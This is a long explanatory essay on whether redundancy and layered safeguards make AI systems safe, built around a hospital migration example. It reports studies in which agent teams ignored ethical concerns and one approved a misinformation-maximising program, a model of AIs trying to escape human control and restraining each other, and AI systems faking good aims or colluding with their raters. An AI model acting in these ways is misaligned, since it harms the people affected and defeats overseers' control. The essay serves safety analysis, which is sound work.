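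Compromise does less harm when the task is to estimate a number. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), a team of five small models beat its members on rough numerical estimates, where errors can offset each other, but mixed teams did not beat their strongest member on tasks where one correct solver is enough.

Christiano's remaining concern is that agents that have to argue and criticise proposals have less time to think about their own. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this by giving single agents and groups the same computing budget. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% below a single agent. One agent could look up a recipe, arrange the materials and craft the object in three turns, while groups spent much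 of their budget dividing up the work and reporting back. On financial analysis, where agents could research different topics in parallel, groups scored 57% to 81% higher than a single agent.

### Plans that only one agent understands

A migration takes many actions, and voting on each one separately can destroy the group's redundancy. Suppose all three agents propose sound but different plans, and the group takes the first step of agent A's plan, freezing new prescriptions. The group must then copy the pending orders within the hour, but only A's plan includes that step. If A fails, B and C cannot take over, because their plans began differently.

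Christiano's answer is to have the agents develop a shared "consensus" state that replaces one agent's private plan, so that any of them could continue from it. He adds that it would be enough for each pair of agents to share such a state if the third could judge between the two after a failure.

Language models may be poor at continuing reasoning they did not produce. Li and Goyal (2025) tested this in 15 open-weight models in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. They first inserted a passage about a different problem into a model's reasoning on a problem it could solve. On mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, success fell to 74.9% on average. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at mathematics, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

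They also gave ten of the models the start of a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems they could rarely or never solve. On the mathematics problems common to all ten, no model then succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. Continuing such a passage is probably harder than working from a colleague's notes, because the models had no indication that someone else had written it. Even so, the hospital should test whether B can finish a migration that A started before counting B as a backup.

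Li and Goyal found that models trained on a teacher model's reasoning inherited its difficulty in recovering from distractions, even when they had seen only its correct solutions. Agents that learned from the same teacher may therefore all fail to recover from the same distraction.

### Inputs on which every copy fails

In Christiano's mixture, an agent is good or bad before it sees any input. This assumption fits a rare accident of training, such as one run in a hundred producing a model with harmful aims, but not a hidden instruction in the patient database that misleads almost any copy of the model. If the instruction misleads each copy more than half the time, voting makes an error more likely.

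Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem, which he calls *security amplification*, so reliability amplification covers less than its name suggests. A flaw in a model's training would be present in every sample from that model, so three samples from it are not three draws from his mixture. A designer would have to train the agents separately, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that even reward models from different pretraining runs shared errors.

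### Whether well-behaved parts make a well-behaved whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection in 2018 applies even if every agent is good. He compares Christiano's groups to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. The room may understand Chinese, but the person inside cannot use the room to express a preference about dinner. Similarly, an agent's good intentions affect only what that agent understands.

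His test case is a group of agents that each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra but not calculus. Suppose that together they invent an advanced method for training neural networks. None of them understands the method, so none can tell whether the group is using it for good or ill. They are in effect running a program they do not understand, and we cannot predict what it will do from their good character. If the group is instead a search for whatever wins its members' approval, the search may become clever enough to manipulate them.

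Christiano agrees that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. In replies printed with Yudkowsky's critique, he bases his argument instead on the view that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He therefore wants to build weak agents that do no problematic optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He accepts that well-meaning agents can together carry out harmful optimisation, and that the plan fails if they do. The main question is whether difficult thinking can be broken into pieces that limited agents understand well enough to keep harmful optimisation out. Christiano hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

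A study led by Anthropic has since compared groups with single agents directly. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 12 business tasks, once as a single agent and once as a consultancy or software team. The tasks rewarded unethical choices, such as recommending popular fake news. With Claude Opus 4.1, groups achieved more of the business goals but followed Anthropic's published behavioural guidelines less closely. Single agents refused more often, which explained part of the gap on the consultancy tasks, but 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who did not see the AI grader's scores gave the groups' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

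The groups often neglected ethics when they divided up the work. An agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended not to consider the harm that the whole proposal would do. Some agents raised concerns, but the others ignored these concerns and left them out of later emails. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced news-ranking program approved another agent's program that maximised misinformation.

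This supports Yudkowsky's general claim, though the cause is more ordinary than the one he proposed. Most of these agents could have understood the problem if they had looked at the whole task, so better training might fix it. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a task about treating sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 on news recommendation. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap in OpenAI's models, although GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even as a single agent. None of the tasks tested the case that worried Yudkowsky most, in which the problem is beyond the individual agents' understanding.

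### Imperfect copies and a million predictors

Christiano's plan trains each new agent to imitate people or groups of agents. Yudkowsky finds this attractive if the imitation is exact, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would have no hidden behaviour that the person lacks. Ordinary training lacks this advantage. A designer can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals.

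Exact imitation may demand more ability than the original has. A person can outthink a pocket calculator, for example, but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. A realistic system would therefore be an imperfect copy, and its safety would depend on how it differs from the original. A copy that is exactly like a good person but slightly less intelligent is probably safe, but one that only seems right to human inspectors could differ in any way they cannot detect. The plan applies imitation repeatedly, so it needs a guarantee that still holds after many rounds of such errors.

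Christiano replies that he never expected perfect imitation. His agents may make many mistakes, as long as they do no problematic optimisation. To check this, he would use a more capable overseer with access to the agent's internal reasoning, and search for situations in which the agent might behave badly. He considers both problems hard, and says he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either were proved impossible.

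They had also discussed using a very large ensemble to find a faithful imitator. A developer would train a million varied predictors of human behaviour, hoping that at least one was honest. Where their predictions differed, the developer would check what a real person did and discard the predictors that were wrong.

Yudkowsky objects that this requires a million times as much computation, and that the checks may be just as impractical. Suppose a dishonest predictor gives harmful messages a total probability of one in a million and otherwise predicts perfectly. It has to take that probability from the honest messages, so each check multiplies its odds against an honest predictor by 0.999999. A million checks divide those odds by about 2.7, and it takes about seven million to reach 1,000 to 1 in favour of the honest predictor. Yudkowsky doubles this to 14 million, because among a million predictors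 some will be lucky. If each check takes one person a day, that is about 38,000 years of work.

Christiano thinks better mathematics could reduce the checks to a small, fixed number for each bad predictor. His critic Yudkowsky would accept a twentyfold slowdown in computing, but Christiano thinks even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom the approach. He had hoped to avoid the slowdown with an *implicit ensemble*, a single trained system that stands in for a huge number of predictors without running each one. By 2018 he had become pessimistic about this too, partly because even a million predictors might not include an honest one, and had turned instead to verification and to tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. The two men thus largely agreed that adding more predictors would not be enough to produce a trustworthy system.

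### Many weak constraints in one mind

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, is more hopeful about combining many imperfect influences inside a single mind. He argues that an AI told to make people happy would put everyone on a dopamine drip only if it were designed to reason logically from explicit goals and never question its conclusions. A system that treated its reasoning as fallible would take its programmers' protests as evidence of a mistake.

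Loosemore proposes *swarm relaxation* as the alternative, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The system's motives would be spread across these constraints, as its knowledge is. Everything it knew about people, including that they dislike being drugged by force, would then count against the drip, and no single faulty goal could override the rest. He points out that about seven billion human minds already work in roughly this way, while nobody has built a logical AI of comparable ability.

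Weak constraints protect a system from random noise, but constraints learned from the same examples can all be wrong about the same cases. Yudkowsky had already raised this possibility in a passage that Loosemore quotes. A neural network that learns to recognise happiness from a million pictures of smiling people may also accept tiny molecular smiley faces, because none of its examples rules them out. Loosemore finds it absurd that an AI could be intelligent enough to take over the galaxy and still make this mistake. But a designer could make an AI better at understanding what people mean without giving it the goal of acting on that understanding.

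Human minds are also limited evidence. They show that a mind built from weak constraints can be sane, but people do commit atrocities, and no person has had superhuman power. Neural networks, which Loosemore regards as closely related to his design, provide a more direct test. Eisenstein and colleagues trained neural networks as reward models, and optimisation still found bad answers that all the models rated highly.

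### Many AIs restraining one another

If one AI might go wrong, a developer could run many and rely on the rest to stop it. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* describes a simple model of this. Each of *n* AIs has a capability drawn independently from the same distribution, and each tries to escape human control with some probability. The others shut down an AI that tries to escape if their combined strength exceeds its capability.

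The result depends on how well they cooperate. If they cannot cooperate at all, the most capable AI escapes whenever it tries, so adding more AIs does not help. It makes matters worse if more capable AIs are more likely to rebel. If they cooperate perfectly, their capabilities add up and extra AIs are almost always useful. Between these extremes, *M* cooperating AIs have a strength of

*a* × (sum of their capabilities)/*M*ᶜ

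where *c* is the cost of cooperating, from 0 to 1, and *a* is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. With *c* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.37, a hundred AIs with a capability of 1 have a combined strength of only 3.7. A single AI four times as capable as each of them would escape.

The post uses broad guesses for these quantities, including an average 5% chance that an AI rebels. While the AIs are still fairly similar, there is 95% confidence that the probability of a successful escape is at most 15% with ten AIs and 1% with 200. But the model assumes that each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, so the gaps grow over time. At first, an AI one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as capable as the median AI. In the later scenario it is about 24 times as capable, and an escape probability above 10% is still quite likely even with 200 AIs. The post therefore recommends redundancy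 as an early measure whose value will fade, perhaps quickly.

Even the early figures are probably optimistic. The model leaves out the possibility that AIs rebel together, and it assumes that their capabilities are independent, although AIs with the same training could easily share both strengths and flaws. It also applies only where designers have already solved most of the alignment problem.

### How errors spread through a group

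An agent's honest mistake can also spread if other agents build on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted false statements in six widely used agent frameworks and found that a single one could cause widespread failure. The damage depended on which agents passed messages to which, and a group that had agreed on an error tended to stick to it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared several ways of organising agents in 260 experiments on web research, finance, planning, office work and programming:

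| Arrangement | How outputs are combined | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Not applicable | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | Joined together without comparison | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Debating agents | Agents discuss until they agree | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks work | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus messages between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% |

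The 17-fold error amplification for independent agents is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused, not a ratio of failed tasks. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for a single agent, or about 1.2 times as many. The other groups failed about as often as a single agent. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups, error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

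The results also do not show that independent agents are worse than debating ones in general. The program that collected the independent agents' outputs joined them together without voting or looking for contradictions. It had nothing like von Neumann's restoring step and could not correct errors, so a fair test of independence would have added a vote.

Checking reduced some errors. Groups with a coordinator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Coordinators were especially good at catching omitted information. But this rarely led to more completed tasks, probably because the checking used part of the same budget as the task itself. The best single agents also left little room for improvement, and groups tended to do worse on tasks that a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the time.

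Noticing a bad agent does not necessarily limit the damage. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four agents cook soup together in a fast-moving computer game. One of them secretly misbehaved about 30% of the time while remaining cooperative in the chat. The others eventually blamed it in at least 88% of games, whichever kind of misbehaviour it was told to carry out. When it promised one thing and did another, they named it and described the problem in the same message in 61% of games, and the team recovered part of its lost output. When it left ingredients in inconvenient places, they did so in only 31% of games, and output did not clearly recover.

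The bad agent was designed to ignore all criticism, so the others could recover only by reorganising their own work. Naming the culprit without saying what had gone wrong gave them little to act on. Heo and colleagues also tried telling the agents to identify whoever was causing a problem. This helped when ingredients were misplaced, but in games with no bad agent it cut the number of soups by 37.5%. They suggest that agents be extra vigilant only when there are specific signs of trouble.

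## Judge a safety claim that rests on several layers

If all the hospital's agents approve a bad plan, another safeguard, such as a filter or a human sign-off, may still protect the patient records. Harm occurs only if every layer fails at the same time, so the safety claim depends on the all-fail rate.

A broken component does less damage to a layered system than to an average. A scorer that returns 1,000 for every plan ruins the mean, but a filter that lets every plan through leaves the other layers working as before. Several weak layers can also make a strong defence. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 40% of the cases that need them. If their failures are independent, all three fail in 0.4³, or 6.4%, of those cases, and the hospital is safe in about 94%. If they always fail together, it is safe in only 60%, the same as with one safeguard.

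A layer can be worth adding even if it is worse than the existing one. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their misses are independent, 6% of hazards get past both. If the assistant misses everything that the researcher misses, 20% get through and the assistant adds nothing. The assistant would score 70% in both cases if tested alone.

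Each layer also blocks some good plans, and these mistakes can add up. Three layers that each reject 10% of good plans independently reject about 27% in total, while three that reject the same good plans reject only 10%. Ideally, the hospital's layers would miss different bad plans but reject the same good ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates layered safeguards with the Swiss cheese model, made famous by the psychologist James Reason. Every slice has holes, but an accident gets through only where the holes line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random, when they often follow from the way an organisation works. It recommends removing hazards where possible. The hospital could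 do this by keeping its old system and records intact until the new system had run for several months, which would limit the damage from a bad plan.

### The common-cause model

Engineers call an occasion on which a safeguard has to act a *demand*. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply. Engineers call this fraction the *beta factor*. The shared cause strikes in 0.1% of demands, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons in 0.9%, so both fail in about

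0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

of demands, or roughly once in 900. The shared cause accounts for more than nine in ten of these joint failures. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point: a small shared contribution can dominate the risk when the separate failure rates are low.

The model also indicates which improvements are worth paying for:

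| Change | All safeguards fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 925 demands |
| Halve each safeguard's separate failures | 980 demands |
| Add a third safeguard with the same shared cause | 1,000 demands |
| Halve the shared failures | 1,700 demands |
| Remove the shared failures | 12,000 demands |

A third safeguard prevents about 7% of joint failures, whereas multiplying the failure rates would give 99%.

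When failures are rare, the beta factor is almost equal to the error correlation ρ. The errors of Kohli's nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39. Those errors were not rare, but if two safeguards each failed once in 100 demands and their failures had the same correlation, both would fail together about once in 250 demands.

Without such a measurement, the designer has to choose the beta factor largely by judgement. Nuclear engineers look for features that components share, such as their design, installation, maintenance and surroundings. For AI safeguards, these would include the underlying model, the training data, the specification and the people who set the thresholds. The basic beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, but a hidden instruction that fools two AI filters may have no effect on an offline copy of the records.

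Functional diversity makes layers less likely to fail from a shared cause. But *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* points out that an independent layer may still be too unreliable or act too late to be useful. For example, an independent alarm does not help if it detects missing records only after the hospital has overwritten its last backup.

Few researchers have measured joint failures in real stacks of AI safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which tests safeguards on the actions of AI agents, describes an earlier experiment on seven layers protecting a single open-weight model, including text filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal activity. The experimenters labelled the results in three ways, and the pair of layers that stood out for joint failures changed with the labels. A claim about joint failure therefore depends partly on who decides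 what counts as a failure. The experimenters also concluded that they could not identify the mechanism linking the failures from their data.

### Which alignment techniques share failures

In October 2025, Dung and Mai published what they believed was the first dedicated study of which alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF): people rate outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
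- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF): a model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.
- *Debate*: two models argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.
- *Iterated amplification*: Christiano's plan for building capable AI out of weaker agents, here with a person dividing up the tasks.
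- *Representation engineering*: developers find patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai then chose seven conditions and reasoned from how each technique works to judge whether each condition would leave it with a "non-negligible chance" of failing. For example, collusion between AIs cannot undermine RLHF, because people provide the feedback, but in RLAIF the model in training might collude with the model that rates it. Debate could fail at extreme levels of capability because the human judge could no longer follow it, much as a gorilla could not judge a debate between people.

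Their table gives these results:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good aims | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
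| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | – |

If a developer uses only the three cheapest techniques, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, the layers will share almost all their failure modes. All three adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities, and all three depend on a supervisor's ability to judge its work. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those failure modes but cost much more, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might develop them. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, which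 have largely complementary weaknesses, although both may fail if good behaviour in training generalises dangerously.

The table and the text disagree in places. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but according to the table it is prone to neither. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which weakens the claim that it is among the techniques with the fewest. Extreme capability is also listed as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but marked "unclear" in the table.

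A more basic limit is that the table contains no probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that capabilities jump suddenly, and two techniques can fail only if that happens. If each then fails half the time, independently, both fail with probability 2.5%. If each instead fails 2% of the time, still independently, that probability is 0.004%. Both pairs would get the same marks in the table. Two techniques with no marks in common could also fail together for a reason nobody listed.

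Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and do not claim that it covers every technique or failure mode. They leave out monitoring and safety testing, though they consider both promising as additional layers. They also point out that some techniques may not combine at all. Scientist AI, for instance, requires a new kind of training, whereas developers can add representation engineering to an existing model fairly easily. The analysis can still identify shared weaknesses worth testing, and it gives good reason to doubt that a stack of RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training is much safer than any one of them alone.

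### Combining every available idea

*Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* (Nardo, 2022) proposed combining techniques on a much larger scale. Researchers would list every known safety method, turn each into a software module with defined inputs and outputs, and study the "assemblages" they could build from them. One example is an AI that chooses at random from the top 1% of its actions, with a penalty for actions that greatly affect the world. It communicates through a narrow text channel, and people inspect its neural network throughout. Nardo expected larger assemblages to be safer but less capable, so the aim was to find the best balance.

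One commenter objected that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same hard cases, for roughly the same reasons. Another replied that a well-constructed assemblage should keep every safety guarantee of its parts, so including any one method that works would make the whole assemblage work.

The reply is correct when each layer can only block actions and no layer weakens another. The combined system then permits only what every layer permits. If three such layers miss 1%, 5% and 20% of dangerous actions, together they miss at most 1%. But this guarantees only that the system is as safe as its best layer, and the objection was that it may be no safer. If no layer can handle the hard cases, the combined system cannot be relied on to handle them either.

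Layers can also interfere with each other. Choosing at random from the top 1% of a list makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the choice were made from the whole list. If another module collects 1,000 such choices and keeps the best, that limit rises to 100,000, which removes most of the protection. Nardo gives the example of tools that let people read an AI's internal state and tools that let people change it. An AI that gained access to both could use them to modify itself.

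A further comment compared the proposal to designing a fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty designs that don't work. Some features would conflict, and the useful combinations would need careful tuning. The same commenter argued that the Swiss cheese model assumes a working system that needs protection from accidents, while a misaligned AI has no safe state to return to. A reply distinguished giving an AI the right goals from containing one whose goals may be wrong. Layers are much better suited to containment. The hospital can use a deletion limit and an offline copy without knowing why its planning system makes mistakes, but adding more barriers like these won't make the plans good.

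### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence. Two units with identical hardware and software measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that tried to convert a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, so the backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

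The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where the value stayed within the limit because that rocket gained horizontal speed only a fifth as fast. They had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the others, including this one, unprotected because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

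The specification required a unit to shut down after any software exception. The Board blames a culture that considered only random hardware faults. If one unit has a random fault, it makes sense to switch it off and use the other. A design fault affects every identical unit, so the same rule switched off two healthy computers and would have switched off a third.

The Board concluded that feeding simulated flight signals to a real unit on the ground would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' requirements, and the full simulations used software models in place of the real units. Ariane 4's successful flights were poor evidence because they had never exposed the units to Ariane 5's flight conditions. The hospital's safe use of its filters in an earlier, smaller migration would be poor evidence for the same reason.

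### When an extra layer adds risk

Ariane's second unit failed to help, but an extra safeguard can also make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when discussing proposals to put more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An extra component may introduce a fault that disables all the others. People may become less careful when they expect someone else to catch mistakes. An organisation that feels safer may also take bigger risks.

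*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) illustrates the first danger with an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8%. With four, it rises to 3.9%, because twice as many engines might explode. An AI monitor with permission to restore old records creates a similar risk for the hospital, since a faulty monitor could overwrite good records.

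The other two dangers come from people's reactions. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20% of bad plans. The hospital adds a filter that misses 10%, which should cut the share that gets through to 2%. If the reviewer starts to rely on the filter and misses half of the bad plans that pass it, 5% get through, which is still a quarter of the original share. But if managers feel safer and attempt four times as many migrations, the expected number of bad plans that get through is the same as before the hospital added the filter.

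Sagan, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, saw the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as an example of overconfidence. A joint in the rocket booster had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, managers who had wanted to postpone it because of the cold changed their minds when an official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold stiffened both seals, and both failed. Before 1982, airlines were so confident in four-engined aircraft that they taught pilots to treat signs of a quadruple engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1982, as Downer recounts, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 near Jakarta. The crew restarted them after descending out of the ash.

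Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that careless checking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, yet it apparently had switches installed upside down. He adds that conscientious workers will bypass a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door.

These are reasons to check, but they do not prove that extra layers usually backfire. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows that the result depends heavily on how much each added guard is assumed to reduce everyone's effectiveness. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection then peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each addition instead multiplies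 individual effectiveness by 0.85, protection reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. A larger force can also allow guards to work in pairs, which limits the harm one disloyal guard can do. Bunn recommends measuring the effects in exercises with mock attackers.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Shared faults made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence left the system more vulnerable to a shared fault but did not backfire by itself. The simulation does not show how strong these effects are in practice, because Ghaffarzadegan had to assume their size.

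### What tests can establish

Testing all the layers together avoids any assumption about independence, but it takes a very large number of tests. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the 3/*N* rule to surgeons whose operations have had no complications. By this rule, the hospital would need about three million representative tests without a joint failure to support a failure rate of at most one in a million with 95% confidence. If one joint failure occurred, it would need about 4.7 million tests in total.

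Testing layers separately and multiplying their failure rates can understate the risk that they fail together. If two layers each pass 300 tests, each probably fails less than 1% of the time, and multiplying those limits suggests a joint rate below one in 10,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated confidence level. That is true if the layers are independent, but the extra caution does not protect against a shared cause of failure. If the two layers always failed together, the joint rate could be as high as 1%.

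The three million tests must also be independent of each other. Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 attacks on its safeguards and has a model reword each one 300 times. If results for rewordings of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5, the three million tests provide about as much information as 20,000 independent ones. The hospital can then only claim a joint failure rate below about one in 6,600. The 3/*N* rule also doesn't apply to an attacker who studies the safeguards, because anyone who finds one input that passes every layer can use it repeatedly.

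Targeted tests can require far fewer plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction that might fool every layer. Three million random plans would include about 300 of these, but the hospital could write 300 itself. If none got through, it could conclude with 95% confidence that such plans cause fewer than one joint failure per million plans. This works only for causes that someone has thought of, and before the Jakarta flight nobody had considered volcanic ash.

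Layers that are rarely needed also need regular checks. Downer describes a backup part in the Boeing 737's rudder control that could fail without anyone noticing, because the system seldom used it. If a backup breaks once in ten years on average and staff check it once a year, it will be broken about 5% of the time. With weekly checks, this falls to about 0.1%.

### Evidence to ask for

An assessor should ask for:

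1. A precise description of the harm, with evidence that each layer could prevent it alone and in time.
2. The number of cases on which all the layers failed together, the total number tested, how the testers chose the cases, and who decided what counted as a failure.
3. The upper 95% limit on the joint failure rate from those tests. If the claimed rate is lower, the designer should state and defend the assumption that makes up the difference.
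4. A list of everything that two or more layers share, including models, data, specifications, power supplies and staff, with the results of tests in which each shared item fails.
5. Tests of the complete system, with its real components, under the conditions in which people will use it and against attackers who know its design.
6. Each layer's failure rate with the other layers in place, and the date of the last check on any layer that is normally idle.
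7. An account of the faults that each layer could introduce, and of any extra risks that people have taken since its introduction.
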